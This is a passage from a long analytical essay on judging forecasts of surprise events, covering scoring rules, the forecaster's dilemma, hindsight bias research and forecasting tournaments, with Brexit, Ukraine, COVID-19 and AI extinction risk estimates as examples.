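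The logarithmic score shows the same reversal. The calibrated forecaster scores better than the alarmist on all the questions, averaging −0.15 against −0.69, but worse on the 50 events, averaging −2.14 against −0.69. A larger sample would not remove the reversal, because a million questions in the same proportions would produce the same averages.

The comparison is even more lopsided for surprise events. If the calibrated forecaster's own forecasts define what counts as a surprise, the surprise events are the 18 that happened despite a 2% forecast, and the forecaster scores 0.96 on them. But on all 900 questions with a 2% forecast, which anyone could have listed in advance, the forecaster scores 0.02 and the alarmist still scores 0.25.

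### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) argues that if people look at a forecaster's record only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy, and an honest forecaster will look incompetent. Forecasters can suffer when they are judged this way. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and three years later a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

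Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating a quantity, such as inflation, rather than a yes-or-no event. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a forecaster can know in advance and a part that is luck. Both parts follow bell curves centred on zero, with a variance of 1/3 for the knowable part and 2/3 for luck. The best possible forecaster knows the first part and gives it as the forecast. A second forecaster always says 0. A third, the "extremist", also knows the first part but always adds 2.5 to it, a huge exaggeration, since only about one outcome in 160 is above 2.5.

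They drew 10,000 outcomes and scored the three forecasters first on all of them, then only on the largest 5%, those above 1.64.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% | Average squared error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Always says 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

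The extremist's squared error is ten times the best forecaster's over all outcomes, but it is the smallest of the three forecasters' on the largest 5% of outcomes. Outcomes usually reach the top 5% through luck. They average about 2.1, and only a third of that, or 0.7, was predictable. The best forecaster is therefore about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist, who predicts about 3.2, is only 1.1 too high.

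If luck mattered less, the best forecaster would also score best on extreme events. Measured by squared error in this set-up, exaggerating by adding 2.5 beats the best forecaster on those events only when luck accounts for more than about 61% of the variance. Adding 1 does so once luck accounts for about 24%. Judging only on dramatic events would therefore do little harm to an astronomer who predicts eclipses, but it could be unfair to someone who forecasts coups.

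The same reversal appeared when the simulated forecasters gave full probability distributions, and again in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models' forecasts of American growth and inflation for 106 quarters between 1985 and 2011. Over the whole period, the most accurate model treated each variable separately and allowed its behaviour to change over time. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a cruder model that assumed constant volatility looked better. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter. No model has more information about next year than about the current quarter, so this result comes from how the quarters were selected.

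### Grouping by forecast or by outcome

An evaluator can sort the same forecasts in two ways. One is to group all the events given the same probability, such as 32%, and count how many happened. A calibrated forecaster passes this test by definition, and the alarmist fails it badly because only 5% of the events forecast at 50% happened. People who rely on a forecast also want to know this frequency, because they hear the forecast before the outcome.

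The other way is to take all the events that happened and look at the probabilities the forecaster had given them. In the worked example, the calibrated forecaster had given those 50 events an average probability of 21%. An average that low doesn't show that the forecasts were poor, because there is no correct value for it to match. It depends on how predictable the events were, and no honest forecaster could have got it close to 100%.

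Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, showed that sorting by outcome misleads even if the evaluator keeps all the data. He imagines a shop with about 10,000 products and a forecast of each product's average daily sales. Actual sales vary randomly around these averages. The best sellers on any given day are mostly products that happened to sell more than their average, so even a good forecast will be too low for them. Yet most people would assume that good forecasts for best sellers that sold 1,234 units that day should average 1,234.

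This is clearest for the products that sold nothing. Every forecast was above zero, so the forecasts for these products were all too high. The same happens with yes-or-no questions, where any probability between 0% and 100% is too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't.

An evaluator can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the size and direction of the apparent error depend on the context. In Tichy's example, ten sales in a day would probably be far more than a small luxury-car dealer expected, but far fewer than a supermarket expected for orange juice. Similarly, if a coup happens, a 20% forecast of it may have been excellent in a country with a stable history but poor in one where tanks were already in the streets.

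Tichy recommends grouping forecasts of similar size and comparing each group's average forecast with its average outcome. Smaller groups show more detail but contain more random noise. This method tests only calibration. Somebody who gave 5% to all 1,000 questions in the worked example would pass, so an evaluator also needs an overall score.

### Scores that give more weight to extremes

People have good reason to care more about forecasts of catastrophes than forecasts of ordinary outcomes. Lerch and colleagues discuss weighted scoring rules, which let an evaluator give extreme outcomes more weight without rewarding exaggerated forecasts.

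An evaluator can score forecasts of a pandemic's death toll by turning the toll into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will stay below a thousand or below a million, and adding up the Brier scores. Doing this for every possible threshold z gives the continuous ranked probability score, ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz. Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the toll will be z or less, y is the actual toll, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual toll was z or less and 0 otherwise. The weighted version multiplies the squared term by a weight w(z), which could be 1 for thresholds above a million deaths and 0 for the rest.

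The weight applies to the questions rather than the outcome, so a forecaster who gave a 40% chance of more than a million deaths still receives a penalty if the outbreak stays small. If the evaluator instead multiplied the whole score by w(y), a weight that depends on the actual toll y, the forecaster would receive no penalty for a false alarm. Lerch and colleagues show that the best strategy under this rule is to report probabilities in proportion to w(y)g(y), where g(y) is the forecaster's actual belief. With the million-death threshold, that means forecasting as if a toll above a million were certain. For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent sound method is to decide which questions matter most before anyone knows the answers.

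In the simulation, a weighted score with a threshold of 1.64 again ranked the extremist last, with 0.575 against the best forecaster's 0.018 (lower is better). But a forecaster who knew nothing and always said 0 scored 0.019, barely worse than the best forecaster, who knew everything that could be known.

Further simulations suggested that weighting usually does little to help evaluators identify the better forecaster. The Neyman–Pearson lemma partly explains why. When one of two competing forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test between them compares the probabilities they gave to all the data, which is close to what the ordinary logarithmic score does. Lerch and colleagues conclude that the only remedy is arguably to consider every available case. *Forecaster's Dilemma* offers no obvious equivalent of weighting for single-number forecasts, which *Evaluation of point forecasts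 for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) aims to provide.

Weighting also fails when no outcome has yet passed the threshold, because whoever gave extreme outcomes the lower probability gets the better score, whether or not they were right. This makes the method useless for judging AI risk estimates. A score that counted only extinction would so far favour the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3%, and 0% over both.

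### When a correct extreme forecast is a bad sign

The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgement. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional economists.

In the model, someone who takes all the evidence into account will seldom predict an extreme outcome, because such outcomes are rare. Forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to do so, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

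A numerical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 10,000 outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Before each outcome, two forecasters see the same clue, which equals the outcome plus a random error with the same spread. The best forecast is half the clue, because on average half of any clue is error. The careful forecaster predicts half the clue, while the overreacting forecaster predicts the full clue.

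About 228 outcomes will be above 2. The overreacting forecaster predicts a value above 2 about 786 times and is right about 145 times. The careful forecaster does so only about 23 times and is right about 14 times. If the two types are equally common, a correct extreme call is therefore about ten times as likely to have come from the overreacting forecaster. Yet that forecaster's average squared error is twice the careful one's, and about four in five of their predictions above 2 are wrong.

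The results of the laboratory experiments matched the model. Denrell (2013) said in the *Harvard Business Review* interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that people who make wild but successful bets are on average the worst predictors, although others remember them for their hits.

The data on economists came from *The Wall Street Journal*, which regularly asks a panel to forecast figures such as inflation and interest rates. The podcast Freakonomics, which interviewed Fang, reports that the study covered seven consecutive surveys of about 50 economists each. Denrell and Fang treated an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average forecast, and they counted how often each economist's forecast had also differed from the average by that much. Economists who did this more often tended to have larger average errors overall, with a correlation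 of 0.53. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, was the least accurate of all, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Denrell also cites the economist Sung Won Sohn, who came first in the last survey after correctly predicting high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys. The story is weak evidence because Denrell chose Sohn for a famous success, much as people in the AI debate choose their examples. The correlation across the whole panel is much better evidence.

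A writer on the investment blog Daily Speculations was also unimpressed by this evidence. The surveys ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and the writer suspected the researchers of choosing a convenient period. Three years is short, particularly as inflation and interest rates move together, so the extreme outcomes were probably not independent. The writer also argued that the correlation is natural because people who often stray from the average will tend to have larger errors. That is true, but Denrell and Fang give much the same explanation. Bold forecasters correctly predict more extreme outcomes because they make more bold forecasts, and those forecasts produce larger errors when nothing unusual happens.

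A correlation of 0.53 means differences in extreme hits account for only about 28% of the variation in accuracy, so some economists could have been both bold and accurate. Denrell's claim in the interview that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is therefore stronger than the data support.

The result depends on how forecasters differ. If they all see roughly the same evidence and differ mainly in how strongly they react to it, a correct extreme call is a bad sign. If some know much more than others, it can be a good sign. In the example with 10,000 outcomes, a third forecaster whose clues contained no error would make 228 extreme calls and get every one right. A single success can't distinguish this forecaster from the one who overreacts, but a count of false alarms can, because the third forecaster has none and the one who overreacts has more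 than 600.

Denrell similarly distinguishes tasks by how much luck affects the results. Nobody wins the Olympic 100 metres by luck, because a runner has to be very fast even to qualify, but luck matters much more in stock trading. This agrees with the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, in which exaggeration helps only when outcomes are hard to predict. Forecasting the events in the AI debate is more like trading stocks than sprinting.

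A forecaster with good judgement can also make a bold forecast to get publicity. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the same newspaper's panel and noted research suggesting that professional forecasters have incentives to be more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. Denrell chose these economists partly because he thought they had no incentive to make optimistic forecasts. If he was wrong, his study may have identified people who wanted attention as well as people who misread the evidence, though both groups' published forecasts would be equally unreliable.

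The finding applies less directly to forecasters who state probabilities. Economists on the panel had to give a single figure, while a Metaculus user who gave a 35% chance of an invasion of Ukraine made no bold call. Denrell and Fang's warning is more relevant to people known for one dramatic success, such as the LessWrong user who made 700% by betting on COVID-19. That profit could reflect good judgement or a habit of betting on disasters, and only the user's other bets could show which.

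### What each side's list leaves out

A list of wins leaves out false alarms. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that his mother, a self-proclaimed psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year. She had been right twice in the previous 15 years and often talked about those two years, so Levitt had to remind her of the other 13. If her predictions count as 100% forecasts, her Brier score is a perfect 0 for the two crash years and 0.87 for all 15.

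Levitt added that forecasters have every reason to advertise their hits, but nobody gains much by listing someone else's 118 false predictions. People who cite COVID-19 to show that rationalists can recognise an emerging catastrophe would also need to look at what rationalists wrote about other outbreaks and other dangers that came to nothing. The record on Ukraine should include the 90% probability that the same forecasters gave to the fall of Kyiv. Readers would also need to know how often Metaculus gave high probabilities to invasions that never came.

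A list of misses leaves out the quiet periods that forecasters rightly expected to be quiet. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance each January from 2012 to 2024 that Assad would fall that year, and another gave 70%. In 2024 alone, the first has a Brier score of 0.81 and the second 0.09. Over all 13 years the first has 0.07 and the second 0.46. (Even this comparison is a little kind to the second forecaster, because the series stops in the year that Assad fell.)

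Predicting that nothing will change deserves limited credit. Tetlock pointed out on Freakonomics that anyone who predicted each year that Hosni Mubarak would remain president of Egypt would have done extremely well for a long time. He warned that very unpredictable places often look predictable for years. A forecaster who gave Mubarak's fall a 5% chance every year and one who gave it 0.1% would have looked almost equally good until 2011, when the second would have proved badly overconfident.

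Defenders' lists of wins and critics' lists of misses both consist of events that happened, so both make high probabilities look better than they were. Defenders credit people who gave a high number, and critics blame people who gave a low one. A list of failed doomsday prophecies would have the opposite bias, because nobody could beat a forecaster who always said 0%. The bias toward high probabilities in lists of misses is another reason why Brexit and Damascus are poor evidence against high AI risk estimates.

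### The same dispute in intelligence studies

Historians and political scientists who study surprise attacks have had a similar debate. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) explained why the United States failed to foresee Japan's 1941 attack. American officials had plenty of warning signs, but these were buried among many misleading ones. Later writers found similar problems behind other surprise attacks, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973.

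Ariel Levite argued in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) that nobody can learn what causes surprise by studying only surprises. Misleading signs and wishful thinking may be just as common when intelligence services correctly anticipate an attack. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had discovered Japan's plan and the US Navy was waiting. Levite concluded that the quality of the information mattered much more than earlier writers had allowed.

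Richard Betts, a leading member of the school that Levite was criticising, replied that the two cases weren't comparable. By the time of Midway the countries were at war, so American analysts no longer had to judge whether Japan would attack at all. The same problem can arise when someone adds successes or quiet periods to a list of forecasting failures. If forecasters faced a different kind of question in the added cases, the comparison will mislead in a new way.

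The 1973 Arab-Israeli war shows how much a study can miss if it starts with the surprise. That spring, Israel's military intelligence thought war unlikely even as the army took expensive precautions, and no war came. In October it made the same judgement and was disastrously wrong. Its confidence in October is easier to understand given that those who raised the alarm in the spring had seemed mistaken.

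False alarms are harder to count in this field than in most forecasting tournaments, because a warning can prevent the event it predicts. If an enemy sees that the defenders are ready and calls off the attack, the warning that prompted the defence looks like a mistake, as warnings about the Y2K bug did.

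## Hindsight bias and the memory of dramatic cases

After the attack on Pearl Harbor, people blamed the naval commander there, Admiral Kimmel, for missing warnings that by then seemed obvious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Wohlstetter's account of that blame strongly influenced his doctoral research on hindsight bias. This is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was or how likely they had thought it was. Almost everyone who argues about Brexit or the invasion of Ukraine today knows what happened, so the bias could affect both sides.

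### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know. One account described a war that began in 1814 between British troops and Gurkha raiders from Nepal. Some students did not learn how it ended, while others read an extra sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

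| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and the estimate rose every time. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The odds rose most for unlikely outcomes, which include all surprise events. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the importance of British officers learning caution after sharp reverses at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among students who believed the Gurkhas had won.

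Some of this could be sensible learning. If someone draws two red and two blue balls from an urn with an unknown mixture, and the next ball is blue, they should conclude that blue was more likely than they had thought. Fischhoff therefore told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. He asked 94 more to guess what students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. This last task resembles judging an old forecast, which also requires people to imagine how the evidence looked to someone who didn't know what would happen.

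### Students' memories of Nixon's trips

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. After the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth asked 119 of the students, without warning, to recall their estimates.

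When the students believed an event had happened, about three-quarters of them tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events they believed hadn't happened. Only 57% tended to remember giving those a lower probability than they actually had, which could easily be chance.

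Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers, and it implies that students who had given an event a 20% chance remembered giving it about 61% if they believed it had happened, but about 20% if they believed it hadn't. Part of that gap may not be hindsight bias, because a student who had carelessly given 20% to a likely event would probably have given a higher number on a second try anyway.

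As far as the students knew, 10% of the events they had originally called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. People who misremember their forecasts this way could honestly say that they are rarely surprised. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence draws a parallel with intelligence analysts, who rarely seem very surprised by events they are following, or rarely let it show.

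### Three effects that can move in different directions

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three beliefs that people often express as "I knew it all along". The first is a misremembered forecast, as when someone who gave the invasion of Ukraine a 35% chance in December 2021 now remembers saying 60%. The second is that the event was inevitable, as when someone thinks Putin was always bound to attack. The third is that the event was foreseeable, as when someone who made no forecast feels sure they could have predicted the war.

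People can remember their expectations as closer to the outcome than they were without coming to see the outcome as more foreseeable or inevitable. In one experiment in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable it was fell by 12.6 and 8.5 points.

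Motives may explain some of the differences. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of something that went wrong tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, which spares them blame. Bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes them look perceptive. If so, forecasters who missed Brexit have a reason to call it unforeseeable, as their critics do to call it obvious.

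A good explanation also strengthens hindsight bias. Surprising outcomes can produce more of it than expected ones, but only if people can explain the surprise. Writers have had years to offer explanations for Brexit and Trump's 2016 victory.

### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called it small. That correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses agree fairly well. Both also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance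 between two cities, which makes the average a poor guide to judgements about wars and elections.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists their effect as 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but the description is so similar to the Brazilian study's that both may have used the same participants.

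### Studies of the famous cases

Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, asked Canadians and Americans in mid-2020 to predict case and death counts in six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, they showed 175 of these people the current counts and asked them to recall their predictions. On average, the recalled predictions were less than half as far from the truth as the original ones. However, a programming error had removed the control questions, so regression to the mean may explain part of the change, because people who guess wildly the first time tend to give a more moderate number the second time. In a second experiment, new participants saw the counts and then guessed what a similar person would have predicted two months earlier. Their guesses were also closer to the truth than the original predictions.

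The study mostly found no hindsight bias in the other two beliefs. Participants rated the pandemic as unforeseeable, averaging −1.21 on a scale from −3.5 to 3.5. Two months later the average had risen slightly to −1.04, but the second experiment found no such rise. Belief that the pandemic was inevitable grew only among Americans in the second experiment. Participants saw COVID-19 as a surprise even while they misremembered their own predictions about it. But the study began in June 2020, so it can't show how memories of that January and February changed, the months that matter for judging whether LessWrong was early.

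Political loyalties may distort memory too. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) summarises research which found that polarisation between vaccinated and unvaccinated people made memories of the pandemic less accurate.

One small study of the 2016 election found the opposite of hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias in the 2016 Election*, a conference poster by Myers, Grise and Myers (2019), compared students' predictions before the vote with judgements a week after it. The students rated a Clinton victory as more likely in hindsight. Burke (2016), in *Hindsight Bias for the 2016 Presidential Election*, had predicted that the bias might be weak or reversed because people would struggle to explain such a surprising result. A week may have been too short for the students to settle on an explanation, and they might answer differently today.

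The closest evidence on Brexit comes from a national referendum on abortion. In *Just as I expected?* (2023), people estimated the chance that the measure would pass a week before polling day, then recalled their estimates a week and a year afterwards. Those on the losing side remembered thinking the result roughly 16% more likely than they had said, while those on the winning side showed a weak effect in the other direction. By analogy, people who voted Remain may now be the most likely to think they expected Brexit. The comparison is uncertain because surprise also changed the size of the effect, and Brexit surprised many Remain voters.

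### How the same bias helps both sides

Suppose that knowing the outcome doubles the odds people assign to it, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment. A critic looking back at Brexit would think the evidence had pointed to a 37% chance of Leave rather than the superforecasters' 23%, so the miss would seem more avoidable than it was. If the same shift affected memory, a forecaster who gave the invasion of Ukraine a 35% chance would remember saying 52% and could sincerely claim to have expected the war.

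Hindsight bias helps the Ukraine forecaster only if nobody checks the original probability. Readers who know that Russia invaded will see 35% as too low, just as they see 23% for Leave as too low. Defenders therefore gain most from citing successes without a recorded probability, such as LessWrong's warnings about COVID-19, because people can remember a vague warning as a confident forecast.

These experiments measure averages, mostly among students and online volunteers, so they can't show that a particular writer on AI risk is biased. In Fischhoff's first experiment, slightly over 70% of the students who knew an outcome rated it more likely than the average student who didn't know it. Without any bias, roughly half would have done so. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009), in *Hindsight bias redefined*, called "knew it all along" a misnomer because their participants remembered quite well that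 they had been uncertain.

To show that a writer misremembers a forecast, a critic would need the original and a later account of it. Some people in this debate have volunteered wrong forecasts that they could have forgotten. Aaronson admitted telling a friend that flu was the greater risk, and de Neufville recalled saying "probably not" about the invasion of Ukraine.

### Other reasons that memory favours dramatic cases

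People can also judge a forecast unfairly without misjudging what the evidence showed. Someone might accept that 23% was a reasonable forecast for Leave and still mark the forecasters down because Leave won. This is outcome bias, which the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated in 1988. They asked people to grade decisions, and people gave better grades to the ones that had turned out well, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Giroux and colleagues cite a 2015 study of the London Olympics that found independent effects of outcome bias and hindsight bias.

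Vivid events are also easier to remember. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Many people remember the fall of Kabul, but few could name a government that forecasters rightly expected to survive the same year. Fischhoff and Beyth found weaker hindsight bias for events that hadn't happened, and suspected this was because people may not notice when nothing occurs. Someone who relies on memory for examples will therefore list mostly surprise events.

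Some predictions are remembered only because somebody had a reason to repeat them. GreenBook's *How I Beat the Pundits and Predicted a Trump Presidency* (2017) strings together its writer's old posts and tweets as proof of having predicted Trump's victory. The last one, from five days before the vote, drew a parallel with the Chicago Cubs' unlikely baseball championship. The article then admits that the writer had made no such prediction. If Clinton had won, nobody would have looked at these tweets again. The January 2020 comment that Metaculus publicised after the pandemic had spread is more impressive because it was about the virus, but it also became well known because somebody had a reason to repeat it. Even readers who remember such a prediction perfectly will be misled if they never hear about the ones that failed.

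### Excuses for misses

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how experts explained their failures in Tetlock's earlier forecasting tournaments. Experts whose confident predictions had failed often said they had almost been right. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that hardliners nearly succeeded in their coup of August 1991. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, or that an outside shock had intervened. Experts whose predictions came true seldom said they had almost been wrong. The experts also remembered their own forecasts as better than they had been, and their rivals' as worse.

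Such excuses can be true. Gardner was right that slightly higher turnout in three states would have made Clinton president, and that matters when judging a forecast that gave her a 70% chance. But the excuse is one-sided because people apply it only to their misses. Someone who says the forecasters of 2016 were almost right should also accept that Caplan, who won his bet on the European Union by a month, almost lost it. Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating every miss as a failure of judgement and every success as luck.

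### Remedies that researchers have tested

Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 experiment, some doctors who knew a patient's diagnosis gave a reason why each of several competing diagnoses might have been correct. This reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it. For the invasion of Ukraine, a reader might try to explain how the January talks could have led Russia to withdraw its troops. Two or three alternatives work best, because people who try to think of ten find it difficult and may take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was inevitable.

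Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Their 2004 analysis grouped many kinds of remedy, so ineffective ones could have masked an effective one. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found that people who had given hindsight estimates lowered them when asked to judge the same events from a foresight perspective. At least some of the bias therefore depends on how the question is asked.

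A written record corrects misremembering more reliably, if people look at it. The students in the Nixon study had written down their forecasts, but the researchers kept the questionnaires. The students' memories were about as biased as the guesses of others who had made no forecasts and were asked what they would have predicted. A record does much less to correct the feeling that an event was foreseeable. Anyone can look up Metaculus's 35% for Ukraine, but the number alone doesn't show whether the evidence available that December justified 35%, 20% or 60%.

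## What systematic records show about surprise questions

Most of the evidence that some people forecast unusually well comes from tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project won them. According to Tetlock and colleagues, its average Brier scores across more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals. The rivals included an official control group, other research teams and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded with access to classified information.

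Few of these were surprise questions. The experts who wrote the questions estimated in advance how likely each event was, and the tournaments used events with estimates between 10% and 90%. One question was whether Assad's government would collapse in 2013.

IARPA wanted to learn who forecasts well and how to improve forecasts, so it needed questions on which good and bad forecasters would get different scores. Tetlock and colleagues give two examples of useless questions. Hardly anyone can do better than chance on whether the S&P 500 will rise tomorrow, and nearly everyone will be right about whether a nuclear war will kill 100 million people tomorrow. If a tournament asked only about events with a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who always said 1% would average a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always said 0% would average 0.0100. If the true probability were 30%, a forecaster who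 always said 30% would average 0.21, and one who always said 0% would average 0.30.

Forecasts for several of the famous cases fall within the tournaments' range of probabilities. Forecasters gave a 23% chance to Leave, about 35% to the invasion of Ukraine and 30% to the fall of Assad in 2024. The superforecasters' estimates of 3% for the spread of COVID-19 and 6% for the fall of Kabul are below it, as are the XPT's median estimates of 3% and 0.38% for extinction through AI. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that superforecasters can forecast a question like Brexit, but poor evidence that they can tell a 3% risk from a 0.38% one.

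Forecasters could go below 10% once a question was open, and presumably often did as the deadline approached. But giving a low probability to a coup in the last week of a quiet year is fairly easy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. Feedback on such risks comes slowly, and short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find.

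### Borders and nuclear weapons up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock's older study of political experts mostly covered events up to five years away. The experts had trouble beating a simple rule that assumed past frequencies would continue. Tetlock also asked a few questions with much longer deadlines, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results.

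Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to countries' borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did well. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average of 72% to the changes in nuclear status that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% among non-specialists. Specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists, and both groups expected too few changes. Border changes given less than a 50% chance happened 9% of the time, compared with 3% for changes in nuclear status.

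The experts chose probabilities in steps of 10%, and the researchers told them to round anything below 5% down to zero. About 65% of the answers, or roughly 4,200, were zeros. Of all the answers, 393 gave less than 50% to something that then happened. Even if all 393 had been zeros, events rated at zero would have happened only about 9% of the time. A calibrated group using the same rounding rule would have been wrong on fewer than 5% of its zeros. The experts may therefore have been too quick to rule things out, but the events they ruled out usually did not happen.

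The thousands of answers depend on far fewer events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead counted the same changes repeatedly. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects in which 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years, so they too avoided the rarest events. They acknowledge that they asked easy questions about a placid period of history.

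They made one exception in 1997, when they also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the nuclear specialists gave 11% for the next 25 years and the others gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. But this is weak evidence that their forecast was more accurate, because someone who had trusted the two numbers equally should now give the specialists' number a credence of only 52%. If someone had used a nuclear weapon by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year questions, at 0.85 against 0.73.

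For the century up to 2097, the specialists gave 40% and the others 42%. These estimates were so close that knowing which group had forecast better so far didn't help in choosing between them.

### Low probabilities on forecasting platforms

Data on such distant forecasts are rare. niplav, a pseudonymous writer who has studied how accuracy changes with lead time, was not aware of any large dataset of resolved forecasts made more than ten years ahead. Metaculus launched in 2015, and by early 2023 only eight of its questions could be scored on forecasts made even five years before they resolved. The number has presumably grown since, as questions from the site's busier years have resolved.

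*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* combines 798 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists write and judge their own questions. On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap seemed to grow with lead time. On PredictionBook, even events given less than a 50% chance generally happened less often than forecasters expected, the opposite of what a list of famous surprises suggests.

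The result can't be extended to very small probabilities. A straight line fitted to PredictionBook forecasts made more than five years ahead implies that events forecast at 50% happened about 32% of the time. The line reaches zero at a forecast of 13% and gives negative frequencies below that, so it can't be used to judge a 3% forecast.

The post suggests that forecasters are reluctant to assign a probability below 10% to an event that sounds plausible and is years away. Its writer admits to feeling this reluctance. People who answer surveys about AI might feel it too, which would make their estimates too high, but it evidently did not stop the superforecasters who gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance.

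PredictionBook's average Brier score improved from 0.162 for forecasts made less than a year ahead to 0.140 for those made more than five years ahead. Users gave fewer high probabilities in the long-range forecasts, probably because they asked different kinds of question, and a forecaster can get a good score by giving low probabilities to events that seldom happen. The better score therefore doesn't mean that the distant future is easier to predict.

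### Long shots in prediction markets

Prediction markets provide many more questions, though mostly with shorter lead times. Researchers have known for decades that gamblers tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites a study that found this bias across 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. However, it also cites studies that found the reverse in betting on baseball and ice hockey.

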